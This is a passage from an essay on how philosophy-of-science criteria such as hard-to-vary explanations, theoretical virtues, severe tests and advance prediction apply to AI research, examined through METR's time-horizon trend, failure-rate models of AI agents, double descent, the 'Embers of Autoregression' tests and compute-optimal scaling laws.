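The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), asks whether the parts of an explanation could be swapped for others that would serve just as well. If they couldn't, he calls the explanation hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter while her daughter was in the underworld, but a different goddess with a different sorrow would have explained it equally well. If the Greeks had learned that the southern hemisphere has summer during the Greek winter, they could have adjusted the story to fit. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and nobody can remove that consequence without giving up the tilt or the geometry of sunlight.

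The Cerebras formula is easy to vary. If the largest model had come out at 1.62 instead of 1.572, the team would have fitted slightly different values for the three free numbers, and no other belief would have had to change. The sentence about compute is even easier to vary. If a model with more compute had a higher loss, a defender could say that its developers had used the compute badly, without saying what using it well means.

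It is difficult to state the demand precisely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose that an explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises the value of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data it was fitted to, and k(E) measures how complex E is. If k simply counts adjustable parameters, this is Akaike's criterion again, multiplied by −½. A fitted curve can then pass merely because its numbers are the best-fitting ones and none of them is superfluous, even if nobody knows why it fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add in words that the edited explanation should also do worse on new data. That is closer to what Deutsch wants, but no one can check it until the new data arrive.

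Deutsch's demand that an explanation be hard to vary also doesn't determine what explains what. The scaling formula and its inverse have the same three free numbers and are equally easy to adjust, so his condition doesn't rule out the inverse. Hempel's conditions don't rule it out either. The accounts based on interventions and mechanisms rule it out directly, while unification does so only with help from other knowledge.

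### Lists of virtues for theories of AI

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that scientists choose between theories by weighing several qualities. In an essay published in *The Essential Tension* (1977) he named five:

- accuracy, or agreement with observation
- consistency, both within the theory and with other accepted theories
- scope, or consequences beyond the facts it was designed for
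- simplicity
- fruitfulness in revealing new phenomena or new connections

Kuhn regarded these as values and not as rules, so two scientists who accept all five may still choose different theories.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Kuhn's criteria to AI research, counting the two kinds of consistency separately. They conclude that grading most of the field this way makes little sense because most papers don't propose theories. Researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely say in advance what a model will do, though forecasts of loss are a notable exception. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour during training, as well as why it gave a certain output. The claim about compute at least addresses a question of the first kind.

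Biderman and colleagues judge progress by three abilities: predicting a property of a model from its training set-up, correcting a run that is going wrong, and designing training so that it produces a chosen property. The third is still far off even for simple goals. For example, no known training method makes an image generator show women in each profession as often as women actually work in it. Matching that proportion in the training images isn't enough. Biderman and colleagues do not treat these abilities as proof of understanding, because a team could predict by fitting a curve, or find a good design by trying enough configurations, without knowing why either worked.

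Two research teams in mechanistic interpretability had given incompatible explanations of what seemed to be the same model, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote their Explanatory Virtues Framework to help with such choices. It collects properties that they take to be signs of truth. The framework compares only explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a chain of causes and make testable predictions.

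The Bayesian part of the framework uses probabilities. An accurate explanation gives a high probability to the data, while a precise one concentrates its predictions on few outcomes. Co-explanation is the extra credit for tying observations together, which they define as

log [ P(all the data) / (P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ)) ]

with every probability calculated on the assumption that the explanation is true. Suppose an explanation implies that two networks will either both learn an algorithm or both fail to, with even odds. If both learn it, the explanation gave that outcome a probability of 1/2. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives only 1/4, so the co-explanation is log 2. An explanation that treated the networks as unrelated would score zero.

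The framework takes consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness from Kuhn, and defines fruitfulness as the probability an explanation gives to data that nobody had when the explanation was devised. Its Deutschian criteria are that explanations be falsifiable and hard to vary. The nomological part, which goes back to Hempel, favours explanations that appeal to general laws or principles of neural networks. None of the formulas depends on which variable is the cause, so an inverted scaling formula would fail only because the framework requires a causal chain at the outset.

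Ayonrinde and Jaburi then judged whether four methods take each virtue into account well, moderately or poorly. Clustering, which sorts a network's inputs or internal states into groups, gives simple, testable summaries but doesn't identify causes. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, do well on testability. But some features hardly affect the network's output, and researchers can lengthen the list without a clear reason, so the explanations may be easy to vary. Circuits, which are causal diagrams of parts of a network, do well on accuracy and poorly on unification and general laws. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance, do best overall, but nobody yet knows how to make them work for much larger models.

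They conclude that the field neglects simplicity, unification and general principles. They suggest that a researcher who lists all the features in a model may be like a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how beetles evolved. Two researchers assigned the scores using a written rubric. They did not test whether higher-scoring methods produce true explanations more often, so the claim that the virtues are signs of truth rests on philosophical argument.

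Simon and colleagues list seven requirements for the theory of deep learning they hope for, modelled on the mature branches of mechanics. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the Cerebras formula.

| Requirement | Meaning | The Cerebras formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | follows from a first-principles description of training | no, its numbers come from a fit |
| Mathematical | makes unambiguous quantitative statements | yes |
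| Predictive | simple, repeatable measurements support its claims | yes, for models trained by the same recipe |
| Comprehensive | covers training, internal representations and final parameters in a single picture | no, it covers only the final loss |
| Intuitive | is simple and makes deep learning less mysterious | simple, but the fall in loss stays mysterious |
| Useful | gives engineers a scientific foundation | partly, since it helps them plan runs |
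| Humble | is explicit about where it breaks down | no, nothing in it marks its limits |

Humility has no counterpart in Kuhn's list, where wide scope counts in a theory's favour. It fits Woodward's account better, because he accepts that a relation can explain even if it holds only within a limited range. Humility may be the most valuable of the seven for anyone who wants to extrapolate. Simon and colleagues point out that physicists teach a theory together with its limits.

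### Where the criteria conflict

Kuhn illustrated the difficulty with Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre of the planetary system. His theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, which had the Earth at the centre, until Kepler revised it decades later. It also conflicted with the physics of the time. Which theory was simpler depended on what one counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed fewer circles to account for the broad pattern of the planets' movements.

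Simplicity is just as ambiguous for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Sparse autoencoders usually favour explanations with few active features, but minimising description length instead gave researchers a principled way to decide how many features to list in total.

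Even with an agreed measure, simplicity and accuracy conflict. The most accurate explanation of a network's output is the full list of calculations that produced it, which for a 13-billion-parameter model means tens of billions of operations per token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this list is causal, precise, consistent and testable, but they do not consider it a good explanation because it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. A formula that uses only compute is much simpler, but it is nearly 2% off for Pythia. Separate terms for model size and training text might correct this error, but they would add more numbers to fit.

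*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* measures faithfulness and complexity separately and treats the search for an explanation as a constrained optimisation problem. This makes the trade-off between them explicit, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation, and that depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer budgeting for a training run may accept an error of 2%, but someone who wants to know what text contributes can't, because that 2% may be the text's effect.

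Breadth conflicts with detail in a similar way. A statement about what one neuron does may be exact for one network and false for another that differs only in its random starting values. Biderman and colleagues therefore want researchers to describe mechanisms at a level where the description holds from one network to the next, which means leaving out some of what happens in each. Simon and colleagues also accept this loss of detail, and compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world.

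Woodward warns that a generalisation can describe many different systems correctly and still fail under intervention. For example, barometer readings fall before storms in many towns, but moving the needles would not change the weather.

### The case for prediction alone

Some philosophers think science can do without deep explanations. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem held early in the twentieth century that explaining things would mean knowing their essential natures, which science cannot discover. Van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is right about everything observable. If two theories agree on every possible observation, no evidence can favour one over the other, so believing in one theory's unobservable mechanisms adds a risk of error without providing any further test. He regarded explanation as a practical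 use of theories, and did not think that a theory's success at explaining gave any additional reason to believe it.

The argument is weaker for neural networks than for atoms, because researchers can record every parameter and change any of them. It still has some force. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that the features researchers use in explanations are not the parameters themselves. Researchers have to posit these features, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

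Many people in AI hold a more practical version of the view, which Biderman and colleagues call "engineering sufficiency." Its supporters think large-scale experiments, benchmarks and repairs after training are enough as long as systems keep improving, and they can point to a long run of successes that owed little to theory. Others expect AI systems to do the research themselves and think it won't matter whether people can follow the results if the models get better.

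Biderman and colleagues answer that without theory, developers can't foresee failures, and that what works at one scale is a limited guide to what works at the next. A defender of prediction could accept much of this, since these are complaints about overly narrow predictions, which wider data and better curves might fix. Curves already predict well when only the scale changes, and an explanation could hardly have improved on Marin's forecast.

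Predictions are harder to assess for a condition from which nobody has data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which we can believe only for outside reasons such as the oracle's record. That record comes from past conditions, so to rely on it we have to judge that the new condition is like them in the ways that matter, and we can't learn from the record which ways those are. In the 1980s, von Foerster's curve had a better record than most demographers' forecasts, but that record gave nobody a reason to look at birth rates.

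## Advance predictions and repeated tests

A record of successful predictions is more impressive if the predictions could easily have failed. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley used Newton's laws to argue that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same body, which would return around the end of 1758. An amateur astronomer in Saxony spotted it on Christmas Day 1758. A prediction in 1705 that a bright comet would appear at some point in the next sixty years would also have come true, but people would have learned little from it because it was so unlikely to fail.

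A short calculation shows how much the two successes differ. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a theory after a result equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(result, if the theory is true) / P(result, if the theory is false)

Suppose Halley's theory gave a 90% chance of a comet on that path at that time, and that without the theory the chance was 1%. The ratio of these chances is 90, so the comet's arrival turns odds of 1 to 10 on the theory into 9 to 1. Bright comets appear about once a decade, so the almanac's prediction might have a 99% chance of success if the writer can foresee comets and 98% if he can't. That ratio is 1.01, which barely changes the odds. A vague theory gains little from being right because the result was likely anyway. It also risks little, whereas the odds on Halley's theory would have dropped to about 1 to 100 if no comet had come.

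Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he compared Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what a Newtonian calculation gives, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that he was wrong. Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water and a man who drowns trying to save the child, since either might be compensating for feelings of inferiority. Popper thought that a successful prediction should count in a theory's favour only if it was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else.

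A failed prediction rarely refutes a theory by itself, since the prediction also depends on other assumptions. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where this planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of his predicted position. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain discrepancies in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

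The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged research programmes, which are series of theories that share a core. He called a programme progressive if its changes keep predicting new facts and some of these predictions turn out to be true. A degenerating programme changes only to fit results that others have already found. It tends to collect ad hoc hypotheses, which are assumptions that save a theory from one result but have no other testable consequences. The hypothesis that Neptune existed saved Newton's laws, but it wasn't ad hoc, because astronomers could look for the planet.

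### Severe tests

Einstein's theory also accounted for a drift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than fifty years, but most physicists still count it as strong evidence for the theory, because the theory had no number that Einstein could have adjusted to get the right answer. So the strength of evidence can't depend only on whether a result was found before or after the theory.

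The philosopher Deborah Mayo proposed a criterion that doesn't mention dates. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) she held that a claim passes a severe test when two conditions hold:

1. The result agrees with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well.

The same result can be a severe test of one claim and a weak test of another. The forecast that Dey and colleagues made for their largest Cerebras model severely tested the claim that loss would keep falling, because the forecast would have been far off if the loss had stopped falling. It was a weak test of the formula's exact shape, since other smooth curves fitted to the smaller models' losses would have given nearly the same number. It is often hard to check whether a claim would have failed a test if it were false, because a claim can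 be false in many ways and the test may be sensitive to only some of them.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober asked in 2004 when it matters whether a theory predicted the data or was built to fit them. They imagined Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from part of the data and then predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers from all of it. If we know only that both theories fit all the data, we should trust Penny's more. If Penny had overfitted, her theory would probably have missed the data she hadn't seen, while Annie's may fit well because it fits the noise. But if we know that Annie guarded against overfitting, for example with Akaike's criterion, Penny's advantage shrinks or disappears. Annie may even do better, since she had more data. On this view, an advance prediction is mainly a sign that the theorist did not overfit, and we need such signs most when we can't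 see how many formulas someone tried before publishing one.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, produces one of the most widely used trends in AI. It tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long people need to do them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and timed engineers on them, with about four attempts per task. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the system took.

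METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that the researchers fit to each system's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons both come from this fitted curve. The probability is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

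In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* recalculated the trend on a suite expanded from 170 tasks to 228. The last column of the table converts the doubling times on the new suite into growth per year.

| Systems released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
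|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The choice of starting year matters a great deal. Over two years, the fastest of the new-suite rates gives 23 times as much growth as the slowest. The choice of tasks matters as well. On the new suite the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The systems themselves were the same, but the trend since 2023 became steeper. (The first row hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for systems from before 2023.)

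Someone who picks the starting year after seeing the points is in Annie's position. However, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, METR's original report had already noted that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024, though this was based on only six data points. The later estimates of 2.9 and 3.6 months roughly agree with this, but they still include the points that prompted the suggestion.

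The same commentary also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. This prediction is riskier than "the trend continues for now" because it names a cause and a period, either of which could turn out to be wrong.

Testing the time-horizon trend requires tasks that the newest systems fail, and METR was running out of them. Its new suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and human completion times had been measured for just five of these. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the recent acceleration may be real or a statistical artefact. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements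 above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Above that level the test is no longer severe, because a slow trend and a fast one could easily produce the same measurement.

Equal steps on the chart may also not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI systems depends on its human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A system can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a version of METR's formula did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially with release date, but they see no reason why the nearly straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, which holds elsewhere in the suite,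 should continue for longer tasks.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are contrived and that the people METR timed were few and unrepresentative. METR itself had listed several differences from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and mistakes are penalised in few of them. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but systems are weaker where the work calls for judgement. METR asked the systems to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

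In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the trend with records of how OpenAI's staff use AI at work. He found that the time horizon at 80% success on real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Four months of records from one company are weak evidence, and real work differs from the suite in many ways at once. Still, such comparisons test whether the trend extends from tasks that a program can score to research, which forecasts built on time horizons depend on. Few such comparisons exist. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field has few forecasts old enough to check and no independent validation of its influential models.

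### A constant chance of failure

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length but offers no reason for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed one. A long task consists of many steps, and failing any of them means failing the task. If the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human time, success decays like a radioactive substance:

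probability of success = e^(−ct)

where c is the system's failure rate. The horizon for any success probability p is the value of t at which this equals p, which is −ln p / c. Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon gives

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

The failure rate cancels out, so the ratio should be the same for weak and strong systems. This is a risky prediction, because METR's formula allows any ratio between 0 and 1, depending on β. Ord's theory also explains why METR found almost the same doubling time for both horizons, 212 and 213 days. Each time the failure rate halves, every horizon doubles. METR's formula gives the same result if β stays constant, but it doesn't explain why β would stay constant.

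When Ord wrote, the best system was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose ratio of about 0.25 he considered close enough given the noise. He already knew that figure, so it wasn't an advance test of the theory, but the results of systems released later were. The 80% figures for the two later systems come from METR's announcement, as reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. All horizons are in minutes and come from the old suite.

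| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 80% horizon from METR's fit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 56 | 32 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 | 0.09 |

All three ratios are too low, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the theory overestimates the 80% horizon more than threefold. Chance alone would not explain why all three miss in the same direction, though uncertainty in the 50% horizon could account for much of the error for Claude Opus 4.5. That uncertainty ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and at the bottom of the range the theory implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the reported 27.

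The form of METR's fit is a better excuse. The formula gives very short tasks a success probability close to 1, so a few failures on them can flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

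Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both changes in full to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 50% horizon of 188 minutes and an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, close to the 60 minutes that a constant failure rate implies. This calculation is generous to Ord, because it uses the largest effects METR found across several systems and curves. The published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 also contained a mistake, since corrected, that made the curves too flat. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because even after the correction, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is only about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

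Human results fit the theory even less well. People succeeded about half the time on METR tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their failure rate were constant, a 12-hour task would span eight half-lives, and their success rate would drop to 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, the figure for six hours.) People still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that they may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures may mix people of different ability.

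### Mixed tasks and repeated runs

In a footnote, Ord pointed out that a mixture of tasks could cause the same problem for AI systems. Suppose a system has a half-life of one hour on the harder half of the tasks and 16 hours on the easier half. The failure rate is constant within every task. Across the whole suite, the success rate falls to 80% at 40 minutes and to 50% at about three hours, a ratio of 0.22 between the two lengths. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, and the longer tasks that the system still completes are mostly easy ones, so the average failure rate seems to decline with length.

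Hamilton (2026) measured this apparent decline by fitting a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

probability of success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1 the rate falls as time goes on, and if κ is above 1 it rises. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every system, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones and 0.37 for people.

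This convinced Ord that he had been wrong, and in February 2026 he gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because the estimate was significantly below 1 for every system. He also reported that one of his own predictions had failed. He had been quite sure that Claude Opus 4.5's κ would be closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was so long and its 80% horizon so ordinary. Its κ turned out to be similar to that of other AI systems, and he says he is puzzled.

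Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted better than METR's for seven systems and worse for seven others, so the fits don't settle which to prefer. The two curves almost coincide near the middle, but Ord notes that Hamilton's puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's gives. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. Predicting when systems will be reliable enough for a given job requires knowing which curve is right.

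Even a perfect fit would not show that the failure rate falls within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever METR's curve has a β of 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce the same curve. That condition holds for every ratio up to 0.25. A mixture of tasks whose failure rates *rise* could also produce the curve. So Ord could keep his theory by adding that some tasks are harder per minute than others. This is plausible, and he had mentioned it before the problem arose. But the amended theory is compatible with every ratio up to 0.25, so the addition is ad hoc unless it has some other consequence.

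Zhao found one, which involves running the same task twice. With a constant rate c, two independent runs both succeed with probability

e^(−ct) × e^(−ct) = e^(−c × 2t)

The chance of succeeding twice in a row on a task is also the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long and equally hard per minute. This equality still holds after averaging over tasks with different rates, provided the mix of rates is the same at every length. The amended theory therefore predicts that the curve for two successes in a row has the same value at any length as the single-run curve has at exactly twice that length.

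Zhao tested this using the individual runs that METR has published. On the new suite, the median estimate across systems was a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. Runs of the same task had the same outcome more often than the theory predicts. On the old suite, all five of the strongest systems had intervals that excluded 2, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches to avoid counting shared technical faults as agreement. On the new suite, three of five did. But when Zhao used only the new-suite tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest systems had an interval wholly below 2.

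This evidence counts against the amended theory, but not decisively. It depends on the assumption that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, which METR's data can't confirm. Zhao's preprint is also new, and AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, though Zhao checked the results. If the factor really is below 2, the reason may be that errors accumulate as a task goes on, or that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to test systems on the same task at several lengths, and METR's suite doesn't include tasks of that kind.

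Ord's proposal was good by Popper's standard. It implied a number for systems that didn't exist yet, the number was wrong, and the attempts to find out why led to a new test.

### Ad hoc hypotheses and double descent

Theories in deep learning often make less risky predictions. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) complain that researchers tend to explain each surprising result with a hypothesis made for that result alone. They contrast these narrow ad hoc hypotheses with broad explanatory theories, which cover many cases and so have many chances to fail.

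Double descent is one of their examples. Statisticians have long taught that a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data, while one with too many overfits. As parameters increase, the loss on new data should therefore fall and then rise in a U shape. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to cases where the loss starts to fall again once the model passes a certain size.

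The peak tends to come where the network has just enough parameters to fit every training example. A network of that size can fit them all in only a few ways, so the function it learns has to bend sharply to match the noise in the data. A larger network can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother function.

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that this may only appear to refute the old theory, because the number of parameters may be a poor measure of how complex a network is. The peak is also not expected with regularisation (methods that discourage extreme fits, such as stopping training early). They suggest this may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show double descent.

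Changing the measure of complexity would be an ad hoc rescue if researchers chose a new measure for each network after seeing where its loss rose. They can avoid this by defining the measure beforehand and using it to predict where the next network's loss will peak. The claim about regularisation already makes advance predictions possible, and anyone can test them by training the same networks with and without regularisation.

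Jeffares and van der Schaar made up a theory to show how easy it is to find an explanation that fits only the data it came from. They rounded a network's parameters to whole numbers and counted the primes. The count closely followed the network's performance on new data through double descent, and also through grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has learned the training examples. They also supplied a mechanism, a hidden arithmetic symmetry in the data that favours prime parameters. But the theory gives no reason to expect the count to track performance in another network.

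Their own standard is usefulness, so they would prefer a theory that helps engineers to one that is equally accurate but helps nobody. One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which theories will be useful. They answer that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one. But a narrow hypothesis about one network may be true even if it isn't useful. The more important complaint about such a hypothesis is that nobody has tested it anywhere it could have failed.

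Their remedies include publishing negative results, repeating experiments and preregistration, which means recording a hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration addresses Hitchcock and Sober's worry because readers can see what the researchers predicted and check that they didn't choose the formula afterwards. Marin's forecast of loss was an example. For time horizons, a forecaster could register the tasks, the starting year and the form of the curve. But preregistration alone doesn't make a test severe, because the registered prediction may still be vague.

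### Embers of autoregression

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues derived predictions about language models from the way developers train them. The models learn to predict the next token in text that comes mostly from the internet. ("Autoregression" means producing text one token at a time, each based on the ones before.) McCoy and colleagues reasoned that this training should influence the models even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. A model should do better when the correct answer is likely text and when the task is common on the internet. They also expected the likelihood of the question to affect performance.

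The theory was tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. One was to decode a simple cipher, which takes the same steps whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded it correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A system that applied the rule would have done equally well on both. This makes the task a fairly severe test of the claim that likelihood matters, and since the theory has no fitted numbers, there is little danger of overfitting. But the theory predicts only the direction of the difference, so a gap of five percentage points would have agreed with it as well as the actual gap of 38.

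In 2024 the same researchers repeated the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This was a harder test of the theory than another ordinary language model would have been, because the new training rewards correct answers rather than likely text. o1 did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate when the answer or the task was likely, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

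The difference in accuracy disappears once a model gets everything right, and stronger models may well reach that point on these tasks. A defender of the theory could then look for a difference in the amount of reasoning, or make the tasks harder. Neither change would be ad hoc, because the new tests could also find no difference. But claiming that the traces were still present and no longer affected anything measurable would make the theory impossible to test.

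### What repetition can show

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave similar results in McCoy's tests, but these results are not two independent confirmations, because the same company built both models by similar methods and presumably trained them on much of the same text. If something in that text or in the choice of test sentences caused the effect, it would have shown up in both models.

We can put this in a formula. Suppose each system's result contains an error of its own with variance σ², and that all the results share another error with variance τ². The average over n systems then has an error with variance

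τ² + σ²/n

Testing more systems reduces only the second term. If both kinds of error are typically 20%, the result from one system is off by about 28%, and the average of 14 systems is still off by about 21%. Adding more systems would never bring the error below 20%.

This weakens the argument that changed Ord's mind. All of Hamilton's systems had a κ below 1, but they had all attempted tasks from the same suite. If those tasks differ in difficulty, the mixture lowers every system's estimate, and the agreement between systems reflects the tasks. METR's two suites are not independent either, since Zhao counts 155 tasks that appear in both.

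Repeating a test on similar systems is still useful because it can show that a result wasn't a fluke of one training run or one batch of tests, and a single clear exception can refute a general claim. But repetition can't separate the proposed cause from anything else the systems have in common. To do that, researchers have to change the shared condition, as McCoy and colleagues did when they tested a model with a different kind of training. For time horizons, the obvious condition to change is the tasks, and early results from judgement-heavy work and from OpenAI's offices differ from those on METR's original suite.

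## Scaling laws and the attempts to explain them

The Cerebras formula has one input, training compute, because model size and training text always rose together in that family. To separate them, researchers train models in which the two vary independently, and the formula they usually fit is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect model can't know which of several sensible words a writer chose. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast these terms shrink. If α is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters reduces the size term by 21%,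 and halving that term takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 for Gopher. The team then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a lower loss, 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937, because the additional text lowers the loss by more than the smaller size raises it. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on most of DeepMind's tests.

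### Two ways to divide the same compute

Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with less text. Raising N by 1% and lowering D by 1% leaves the compute unchanged. It lowers the size term by α% and raises the text term by β%. At the best division these changes cancel out, so

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

and the best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), where C is the compute.

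Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI had estimated this exponent at 0.73 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. By their estimate, a developer with ten times as much compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so for the same increase in compute, model size and text should each grow about threefold. With a thousand times as much compute, Kaplan's model would be about five times as large as Hoffmann's. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20.

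Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and Kaplan's to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had planned this decline for one length of run and read off the losses of shorter runs along the way, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. The explanation was plausible, but *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential. Porian's team reproduced Kaplan's result, changed the set-up step by step, and traced the gap to three other causes. Kaplan's team had left the last layer out of its count of operations, used a warm-up phase that was too long for small models, and not tuned the training settings separately for each size.

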